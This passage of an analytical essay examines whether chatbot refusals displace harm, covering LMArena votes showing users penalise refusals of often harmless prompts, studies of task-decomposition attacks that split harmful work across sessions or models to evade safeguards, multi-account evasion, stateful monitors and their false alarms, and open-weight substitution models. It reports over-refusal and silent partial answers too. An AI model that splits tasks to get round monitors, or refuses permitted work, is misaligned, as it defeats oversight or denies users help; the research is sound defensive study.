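Votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, show that people prefer a model that answers. They are more direct evidence than users who stop typing, who may have lost interest. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models side by side and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, so users seem to mind more when a model says it won't help than when it says it can't.

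A visitor to the site who gets a refusal already has the other model's reply on the screen. Elsewhere, that person might need to find a rival service, open an account or learn how to run a model at home. The votes show which answer people would choose if every refusal came with an alternative, but they probably overstate how many people would go looking for one.

Many refused requests were not very dangerous. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful prompts, but when a user takes a joke to another service, the provider loses a customer without adding harm elsewhere. Users were also slightly more forgiving when the tool did flag their prompt, with refusals winning 11% of those comparisons and 7% of the rest. A company that measured displaced harm by counting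 lost customers could therefore greatly overestimate it. Still, someone driven away by a pointless refusal now knows about a less guarded service and may later use it for something worse.

Kireyev and Vitorino used LMArena votes to study how refusals affect the market as a whole. They fitted a discrete choice model, which infers from many choices how much weight people give to each feature of the options. Their model covers whether a user sends a risky prompt and which chatbot that user then prefers, given the chance of a refusal. Strict proprietary models leave an opening for weaker open-source ones because some users will accept a worse answer over none.

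They then simulated a rule that imposed the same moderation policy on every model. Proprietary models could gain market share, because open-source models would lose their advantage on risky prompts and have to compete on quality, where they trail. Such a rule could reduce displacement, since users would have less reason to move, but the drawback is a more concentrated market.

But LMArena assigns models to users at random, so the study estimates market shares from users' preferences, not from observations of users switching models. A uniform rule would also be hard to enforce on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

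### Whether a gentler refusal keeps people from leaving

If users leave because a refusal annoys them, better wording might keep them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested this with 480 participants in the United States, who rated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Each participant received a request and a motive to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. The participant then read one of five kinds of reply:

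- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- an offer of help with a related, safer topic
- a partial answer, which gives general information but nothing to act on, and does not mention that it is holding anything back
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, whatever their motive. Among the alternatives, partial answers did best by a wide margin and cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Nine language models that the researchers tested rarely gave partial answers. One likely reason is that reward models, which developers use to score replies automatically during training, often rated partial answers lowest.

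The participants also rated how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, which is the experiment's closest measure of displacement. But they were playing a role and reading prewritten replies, and none of them had a real need that the refusal left unmet. General remarks about humour may satisfy someone who wants jokes for a book, but someone who wants working malware will notice that a vague answer, however polite, doesn't contain any.

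Participants playing a malicious role also rated every kind of refusal lower than other participants did. The gap was especially large for partial answers, although these remained the best-liked refusal. Softer wording thus seems to help least with the people whose departure matters most. It probably reduces annoyance for nearly everyone, but reduces displacement mainly among the idly curious.

Some evidence from real use suggests that users respond better to longer refusals. Kireyev found that short refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo reduced the rate of continued conversation by 16.6 points, while long ones reduced it by 9.6. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more votes on LMArena, as did those that engaged with the topic of the prompt. Neither comparison isolates the effect of wording, because a model may write longer refusals for some kinds of prompt than for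 others, and LMArena voters tend to favour long replies of any kind.

Partial answers may reveal information useful for causing harm, which would reduce the safeguard's benefit inside the boundary. The researchers could not detect this in the experiment because they had screened every reply for harmful content. Users who do not realise that the chatbot is withholding information may also rely on an incomplete answer. That could keep them from going elsewhere, but someone asking about a drug interaction would be worse off for not knowing that information was missing.

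### Where refused users go

There is little evidence about where users go after a chatbot refuses, and most of it is anecdotal. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes the clearest case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report on what appeared to be the same campaign. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI thinks the campaign probably used Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI's researchers traced hashtags from the report to posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists.

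In this case, the user left, found another model and got at least some of the help they wanted. But an organisation with its own models may have intended to use them all along. If so, the refusal displaced little harm, and the campaign mostly reflected a coverage gap. OpenAI learned of the outcome only because the user came back.

Other users of this kind routinely work with several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and also asked it to research how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Their use of two models is not evidence that a refusal from one led them to the other.

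Companion and role-play apps should offer better evidence, because they have tightened their rules for large numbers of attached users. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found that users were often dissatisfied when they thought apps such as Character.AI or Replika had restricted sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,078 Reddit posts from communities of Character.AI users, who chat with characters written by other users. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much. The researchers suggest that heavily restricted users may move to less regulated platforms, but they did not track whether users did so.

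The posts they quote also describe other reactions. Some users stayed and traded tips for getting round the filter. For others, the refusal ended the activity or led them to scroll social media instead. One, bored with a character that had become passive, wrote of chatting for a few messages and then moving between social media apps. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) analyses 130 Reddit posts and their comments about moderation in six AI tools. It quotes a former user of ChatGPT's image generator who blamed constant warnings: "It's resulted in me just not using it."

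Reddit posts can show that each of these reactions happens, but not how often. People who quit a chatbot may also quit the forum devoted to it, so those who moved elsewhere are the most likely to be missing. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* left out the forum of NovelAI, a writing tool, because NovelAI moderates almost nothing. That made sense for a study of moderation, but people who switched tools to escape moderation might be expected to gather on such a forum.

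*State of AI* (2026) covers 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Role-play accounts for more than half of the tokens handled by open-source models, which the study attributes partly to lighter content filters. This figure overstates the number of people involved if role-play conversations run long, and it does not separate users whom another model had refused from those who started with open models because they were cheap.

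A user refused on a chatbot's website may still get an answer from the same company by writing a few lines of code or finding an app that uses the company's programming interface (API). Lipphardt et al. (2026) compared the web versions of major commercial chatbots with the same companies' APIs and found that the web versions moderate more strictly. An evaluation of the website alone would miss users who switch to the API, but the provider could still find them in its own logs.

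### How much of the displacement rate is known

None of the studies above measures the first factor in the displacement rate (s × a × v), which is s, the share of refused users who take the request elsewhere. Kireyev's figures estimate how a refusal affects whether users keep writing in the same conversation, so they can't be used for s. In GPT-4o's risky conversations, about 93 of every 100 refused users wrote nothing more, and about 90 would have stopped there even if it had answered, many of them presumably because they would have had what they came for. After a refusal, they leave without it, and any of them might try another chatbot.

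The value of s is 0.03 if only the 3 extra users who stopped took the request elsewhere, and 0.93 if all 93 who stopped did. If other services answer 80% of those requests and their answers do as much harm as the original ones would have (a = 0.8, v = 1), the displacement rate is between about 0.02 and 0.74. The true range may be wider, since the 3 extra users could have given up altogether and the 7 who kept typing could have been using a second chatbot as well.

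Evidence on a, the share of users trying elsewhere who get an answer, is also patchy. Lipphardt et al. show that less guarded routes exist, and the prompts resent to GPT-3.5 Turbo show that a second attempt at the same model can work, but neither finding measures the share of refused users who succeed elsewhere. The only evidence on v, the relative harm of that answer, is a hint from LMArena, where voters prefer proprietary models to open ones. This suggests that a user who moves to an open model gets a weaker answer, but voters were choosing the reply they liked, and a reply that people like less can still contain working instructions.

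Researchers could narrow the range for s by surveying recently refused users or by using browsing panels, in which volunteers let researchers record the sites they visit. Either method would suit a sudden restriction, such as Replika's on erotic role-play in 2023, because many users lost the same feature at about the same time. Reusing data from WildChat would be a cheaper start. WildChat offered several OpenAI models and recorded the time and a scrambled internet address for each conversation, so researchers could check how often a prompt refused by one model was soon sent to another from the same address. This would catch only moves within one website, which are the easiest to make.

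## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

Users who are refused help with a harmful task can ask the same chatbot for it in pieces. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from a February 2025 OpenAI threat report in which fraudsters applied for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as any honest applicant might. A filter that checks one request at a time has no grounds to refuse these requests, because the harm comes from what the fraudsters do with all the answers together. Such a filter could stop the fraud only by refusing everyone help with cover letters and interview questions.

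The evaluation boundary here is the single request. If someone is refused help with a whole task and then gets the answer in parts, the refusal has displaced harm from one request to several others, possibly within the same service. If they would have split the task anyway, as most people do with a long job, this is a coverage gap instead. The job fraud looks like a coverage gap, since nothing in the account suggests that anyone first asked for help with the whole fraud.

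The idea of splitting a harmful task among several models goes back to *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The paper showed that a strong model with safeguards and a weak model without them can together complete harmful tasks that either model usually fails at alone.

### Finding questions that test the safeguard

Many safety tests can't show whether splitting a task helps an attacker. Some are so easy that a free model can do them. Others are so mild that guarded models simply answer: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Brown and colleagues therefore built a new set, the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, from questions that met three criteria:

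- Weak models without safeguards do no better than guessing. Otherwise an attacker has no need of a stronger model.
- Guarded strong models refuse the question. Otherwise an attacker can just ask it.
- Strong models willing to answer can do so. Otherwise a failed attack might reflect the model's ignorance and not its safeguards.

Few questions meet all three. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, which gave 4,800 candidates. Several strong, willing models agreed on answers to 4,042 of them, and Claude refused 1,227 of those. The last filter kept only questions that two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs. That left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, so the starting number is uncertain. The same procedure produced 15 cybersecurity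 questions.

The last filter removed 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. Each question has four options, and a model guessing at random would get at least four of five runs wrong about 63% of the time. If the weak models had been guessing, well over 700 questions should have survived. Evidently they could pick the right answer to most of what Claude refused. Picking an option is easier than carrying out a task, but for those questions the refusal probably withheld little that people couldn't get from a free download.

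The benchmark's answer key is a weakness because it relies on agreement among models, one of which also wrote the questions, rather than on checks by biologists.

Brown and colleagues define uplift as a difference between two scores:

uplift = accuracy with the strong model's help − accuracy of the weak model alone

The weak model represents the attacker's next best option. Its accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing because the researchers chose the questions to produce that result.

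### Asking for the whole and asking for the parts

In the main experiment, a program built on Qwen2.5-7B broke each biology question into parts, sent the parts to a guarded model and used the replies to choose an option. The researchers compared this method with asking the questions directly and with four kinds of *jailbreak* (prompts meant to trick a model past its safeguards). The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

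| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Asked in parts | Gain from splitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 | 17.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 3.5 |

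Newer models have replaced all seven, and with only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. Scores below 25% can also mislead, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer but a person who gets a refusal can still guess. Refusals are why GPT-5 scored 1.3%. Its help in parts added about 49 points to that score, but only about 26 points over guessing. o3-mini added about 56 points over guessing, more than twice as much. Splitting the questions made little difference for o3-mini because it answered most of them when asked directly.

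The gain from splitting tends to shrink as models become more willing to answer. A separate test by Brown and colleagues suggests why. When they split the original WMDP questions, which the strong model answered willingly, its accuracy fell. This is good evidence for displacement, since an attacker would do better to ask for everything at once if the model didn't refuse.

If GPT-5 without safeguards would answer all 50 questions correctly, a refusal cuts the attacker's score from 100% to the 25% expected from guessing. Splitting the task restores about 26 of those 75 lost points, so the displacement rate is roughly 0.34. This estimate assumes that everyone who gets a refusal splits the task as well as the researchers' program did, which few casually curious people would. It also treats each correct answer as a unit of harm.

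The safeguards also worked on many of the parts, with GPT-5 answering only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. The benefit to an attacker also depends on how capable their own model is. When the researchers replaced the weak model with Qwen3-235B, a far stronger open-weight model, it scored 73% both with and without GPT-5's help.

Results for more recent models are less uniform. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks in three ways: all in one message, one after another in a conversation, and each in a new session. They counted an attempt as successful if the results contained at least half of the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% for one message, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Since the parts were the same each time, the difference came from how much of the task the model could see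 at once.

Refusals also made up a smaller share of failures when the parts came in separate sessions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful rise, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied none of the components of one task, however the researchers delivered it. The researchers did not test whether GPT-5.6 Sol would also refuse similar questions from honest users.

A model can also detect a problem with a request and still help. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the parts of 600 harmful tasks. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the parts outright and another 19.2% partially, but its answers were still among the more useful ones once a second model had combined them. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% outright and gave less useful material. Partial answers may keep curious users from leaving, but they can also help someone who is collecting pieces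 of a harmful task.

### Measuring what leaks across several answers

Most tests of jailbreaks ask whether a model produced a forbidden answer. By that standard a split task never succeeds, because no single answer is forbidden. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure what the attacker has learned by the end. They record how much probability the attacker's own model gives to the correct option before and after it sees the guarded model's answers, and calculate:

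leakage = probability after × log(probability after ÷ probability before)

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. Multiplying by the final probability gives little weight to gains that still leave the attacker unsure. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the formula gives the second a hundred times the weight because it leaves the attacker confident in the answer.

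Glukhov and colleagues tried splitting up WMDP questions that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe, and ran the same filter on every request and reply. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95 when it asked in parts and 0.43 when it used a jailbreak. Out of about six exchanges per question, the filter raised an average of 0.34 flags for the parts and 1.15 for the jailbreak. The leakage gap was smaller on chemistry questions, and for this attacker it could have been chance. Brown and colleagues object that WMDP questions are a poor stand-in for misuse because strong models answer them anyway. This is a fair objection to using the results to judge the size of the risk, but the leakage measure would work on any question with a known answer.

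They also proved that limiting leakage makes the model less useful. One defence they analyse returns the model's real answer with some probability and a blank otherwise. The probability is the leakage allowed per answer divided by the most that any one answer could leak. If the answers are independent, the limits for each answer add up. If any one answer could leak at most 1 unit and a provider wants to allow at most 0.5 units over ten answers, each answer may leak 0.05 units, so the model must return a blank 95% of the time. Honest users would also get blanks wherever the provider applied the defence.

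Real providers would choose a less crude defence, but it would still have this problem. Glukhov and colleagues derive a more general limit on how useful a model with any such defence can be to honest users who want the same knowledge as the attacker. They compare this with the history of data privacy. Removing names from a dataset did not make people anonymous, because others could identify them by combining the remaining details. Researchers then developed differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person, with some loss of accuracy.

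### Split tasks in real use

Attackers have used this approach outside the laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets around the world. According to the summary in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a program outside Claude divided the operation into tasks that looked small and innocent. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts. The attackers split the work to hide its purpose, which makes this case closer to displacement than the job fraud is.

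The motive is often harder to determine. A man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT separate factual questions rather than how to build a bomb. He may have been avoiding a refusal or using ChatGPT like a search engine, which could probably have given him much the same information.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common split tasks are. Liao and colleagues say that an estimate would require private logs they do not have. The companies' reports are a poor substitute because they include only what the companies found. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. It selected these accounts from a larger group because it had enough detail on their techniques. An attacker who left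 only a harmless-looking fragment in each account would be unlikely to appear among them.

A report of no misuse calls for the same caution. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce what attackers could do with those models. Attackers may have gone elsewhere or given up, but some misuse may also have gone undetected, since a well-disguised split task is the kind a provider is least likely to find.

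### Defences that remember

A *stateful defence* evaluates a user's requests together rather than one at a time. The simplest kind checks only the last few dozen requests, so ordinary use soon pushes the important ones out of that range. Brown and colleagues' benchmark study tests a better version, in which a classifier scores every request and the system keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a second classifier evaluates the saved ones together and determines whether to block the user.

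The researchers report a detection score, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Judging parts one at a time, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored 0.60 as supplied and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. On jailbreaks, the same two versions scored 0.71 and 0.89. Adding the saved history raised the trained classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the score of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. Seeing a common purpose in 30 different requests takes some reasoning, which may be why the larger model gained more from the history.

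A score of 0.86 still leaves a serious problem with false alarms. When the researchers set the defence to catch 90% of harmful users, between 81% and 87% of its alarms were false. When attackers hid among ordinary requests, with one harmful request in 400, the saved history lowered the share of alarms that were false from 99.6% to about 82%.

These figures understate how well detection would work in practice in one respect, because the innocent users in the test also asked fragments of questions about hazardous subjects, which most people never do. But they also overstate it, because real attackers are much rarer than those in the test. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. A provider might reasonably use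 such alarms to decide which accounts a person should review, but not to block people automatically.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, instead relies on experts to list the components that each kind of harmful project needs. A language model checks which of these components the AI's answers supplied in each session, and the system adds them to a running list for that user. Magnet raises an alarm when that user's list covers enough of a project, regardless of what the user says about their purpose.

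On 336 test histories, a detector that checked each session separately found only 44.6% of the attacks, though 96.2% of its alarms were correct. Magnet found 75.0%, with similar precision. A simpler detector that kept the 20 most suspicious messages found 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from keeping any record of earlier sessions. Magnet can find only the kinds of project that the experts have listed.

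Liao and colleagues try to avoid such lists by searching earlier requests for ones that serve the same purpose as the new one, even when the wording and topic differ. A classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 49.5% of harmful requests when given one related request and 76.5% when given five. The search became less reliable when the researchers added requests that looked related but belonged to other tasks. The five search models they compared then ranked a true match first for only 51% to 62% of harmful requests. A wrong match can miss an attacker, and Liao and colleagues warn that it may also combine an innocent person's unrelated questions into something that looks like a plot.

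All of these defences assume that each attacker uses one account. A 2026 study by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the benchmark, drops that assumption. Their monitor groups similar requests from all users as they arrive. A language model reads a group only when a request looks suspicious or the group has accumulated enough suspicion, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay.

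In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same refusal rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87%, compared with 75% for the best ordinary monitor. The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a real service would have far more harmless traffic than either test did. Refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations would also be hard to defend in a large service, because one with ten million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 147,000 of them.

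Six people who knew fully how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. They found weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve it. The exercise also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who find a trick that works tend to try variants of it from several accounts.

A monitor can also flag a split task too early or too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) counted a first alarm as well timed only if it came between an AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. One monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 95.6% of split tasks while raising false alarms on at most 10% of harmless ones, but its first alarm was well timed in 16.6% of cases at best. The best monitor reached 49.5%. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at harmless preparatory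 steps. An early alarm is better than a late one if the user is an attacker, but honest users take preparatory steps too.

The same researchers tested conversations in which the agent refused just as the harm would have begun. With most of the models they tried, monitors focused on the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. A company that counted alarms as prevented attacks would credit the monitor with stopping harm that the agent's refusal had already prevented.

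### Accounts, identity and privacy

Attackers who expect a provider to track accounts can open more of them. According to Brown and colleagues' benchmark study, this takes effort and money, and frequent switching may itself look unusual. A well-funded group appears able to afford it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes companies that collect Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. CyberScoop reports that in a later case Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of sending nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages over 800 a day per account, which a provider could notice. Someone who needs only 12 answers for one harmful task would not produce that volume.

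Stronger identity checks would make new accounts harder to open, and Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could borrow from the rules banks follow to verify customers. But providers would have to make every honest user prove who they are to slow down a few attackers. People without the right documents would lose access, and others might stop asking about an illness or an abusive employer if their name was attached to the question.

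Storing the history also creates a risk. A file of each person's 30 most alarming requests would be valuable to a thief, a court or a government, and it would lack the context that might explain them. Liao and colleagues say that a provider would have to decide how to handle consent, access, auditing and data retention before using a system like theirs. Keeping the data for less time protects users better but makes it easier for an attacker to wait until the record is deleted.

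Stateful defences may cause the most trouble for security professionals. Hugging Face's staff ran into filters that judged their requests one at a time. A system that assessed those requests together would have detected days of attack commands from a single customer, and one that ignored stated purposes, as Magnet does, would have had no basis for distinguishing the staff from an attacker. Any such system would probably need some form of trusted access.

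Even a perfect record covers only one company's service. If a user gets some of the parts from one provider and the rest from another, or from a model on their own computer, each provider sees an incomplete task that may never look harmful. Pooling users' histories across companies would reveal some of these tasks, but it would intrude much more on privacy. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate after it disrupts a case. That can help another provider recognise a known attacker, but only after someone has seen enough of the parts to recognise the attack.

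## Safeguards on one model when others are available

Guarding one company's model may seem pointless if people can download a similar model and run it without filters. Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made moot the debate over Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

The general argument has three premises:

1. Another available model can do the harmful task about as well.
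2. The people who would do harm will switch to it.
3. Whatever delay the safeguard causes them is worth little.

If all three premises hold, the displacement rate is close to 1 and the safeguard achieves almost nothing. But each premise can be true for some people and tasks and false for others. All three might hold for a government's hackers, who can run any model they like, but not for a teenager who tries one chatbot and gives up.

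### How close the substitutes are

Leading open-weight models are roughly three to six months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. By its figures, closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could at the same date.

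The gap in hacking ability is similar. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months. It is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind, using different tests from AISI's. Aspen Digital reports that AISI and its US counterpart found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well below the newest closed models.

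A model that matches an older one on short tasks may still not be an adequate substitute for everything an attacker wants to do. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a model may be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out a whole intrusion. AISI's evidence on longer attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks.

People who can download a model may also be unable to run it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Renting access to an open model is much easier and can be cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

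These comparisons also leave out closed models that the public can't use. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If closed developers hold back their best models, open models will appear to catch up even if the actual gap hasn't narrowed.

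The first premise is therefore much stronger for a closed model from last spring than for this month's. It also assumes that the substitute would exist whatever the guarded model's developer does, which is not entirely true. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless outputs can increase its harmful ability, closing about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model. Anthropic has accused networks of collecting Claude's answers in bulk, which suggests that some kind of copying happens on a large scale. To the extent that open models improve this way, withholding a model entirely would also slow its substitutes, while offering it with a filter would not.

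### Who would switch

The evidence on refused chatbot users is too weak to show how many of them go elsewhere. Commey's paper offers a way to reason about the question by treating people with different resources separately. It is a welfare model, meaning that it adds up the benefits and harms of a decision for society as a whole. A developer has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses among four policies:

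- controlled access through the developer's own service
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- open weights with safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests
- open weights with almost no safeguards

Three groups respond to safeguards on a model. Sophisticated adversaries can steal the model, copy it, buy access through a middleman, or use a foreign model instead. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and run networks, often with little money.

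If the developer restricts the AI model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Whenever adversaries have the higher rate, restriction leaves them without an adequate model for less time, on average, than defenders.

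The chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate at which they find one. After one year, that chance is about 39% for a sophisticated adversary and 50% for a defender, so if the model is equally useful to both, releasing it at the start would have helped the average defender more. The result depends on the rates. If they were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add about 3.7 times as much capability for the average adversary as for the average defender at the one-year mark.

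Opportunistic adversaries find substitutes at a rate close to zero, so nearly all of them would still be without one after a year. A restriction therefore affects them most. The second premise is plausible for well-funded groups but doubtful for everyone else. How much this matters depends on how much of the damage well-funded groups cause.

Some defenders find substitutes quickly, as Hugging Face did when it switched to GLM-5.2. Others may not know which model to use or have the hardware to run it. Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Restricting another model takes nothing from that state but may deprive defenders of a tool. The restriction is then worthwhile only if the misuse by others that it prevents, and the lasting harm it avoids, outweigh what the defenders lose.

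### What a delay is worth

A four-month lead can be enough time for defenders to repair a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it. If open models stay four months behind, defenders with access to the newest closed models get this lead with each new ability. A delay can therefore be useful even if a substitute will eventually arrive.

Defenders benefit only if they use the time. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

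chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish their work, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. With Commey's illustrative values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, defenders need about five months on average. Four months of early access gives them about a 50% chance of finishing in time, and a full year gives them 70%. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are quick (λ = 4), the chance is only 11% even with a year. A longer period barely helps, because the chance can never exceed one in nine at those rates.

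The third premise depends on how fast people update their systems, and the lag between two models' release dates does not measure that. A hospital that takes two years to update its systems gains little from a four-month lead, while a browser maker that can update within days may gain a lot. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

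With all of Commey's illustrative values, none of which comes from data, early access for defenders ranks slightly ahead of immediate open release with safeguards. Controlled access is third, and open release with minimal safeguards is last by a wide margin. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. When Commey allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations and nearly tied for first.

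These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. The results mainly show that nobody can settle the dispute by measuring how close two models are.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Safeguards on an open-weight model may seem useless because a skilled user can remove them. In Commey's model, they still do more good than harm if:

(δm − βfd + b₁ − b₀)/ρ + I₀ − I₁ > 0

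A subscript of 1 means with safeguards, and 0 means without. Commey gives no baseline value for β, so the example below sets it to 1.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards | 0.62 |
| δ | Share of that misuse that safeguards deter | 0.62 |
| d | What defenders gain in ability from the model | 1.50 |
| f | Share of that gain lost because safeguards get in the way | 0.13 |
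| β | Harm prevented by each unit of defensive ability | 1 |
| b₁, b₀ | Other yearly benefits, such as privacy and competition | 0.34, 0.40 |
| ρ | Discount rate, which gives less weight to later years | 0.35 |
| I₁, I₀ | One-time cost of being unable to recall the model | 0.38, 0.52 |

Safeguards deter misuse worth 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38 a year. They reduce the benefits to defenders by 0.13 × 1.50, or about 0.20, and other benefits by 0.06. The net gain is about 0.13 a year, or 0.37 over time after dividing by the discount rate. The lower recall cost adds 0.14, for a total of about 0.51 in favour of safeguards. Sophisticated adversaries do not affect the result, because the model assumes they remove the safeguards and get the same help either way.

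With the other values unchanged, safeguards break even when they deter about a third of opportunistic misuse. It is uncertain whether real safeguards deter that much. Someone who can't remove a model's safeguards may be able to download a copy with them already removed, since "uncensored" versions of many open models are public. An evaluator who gives volunteers only the original model will therefore overestimate δ. A fair test would let volunteers search for an altered copy, as a real user could.

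### Measuring a release against what already exists

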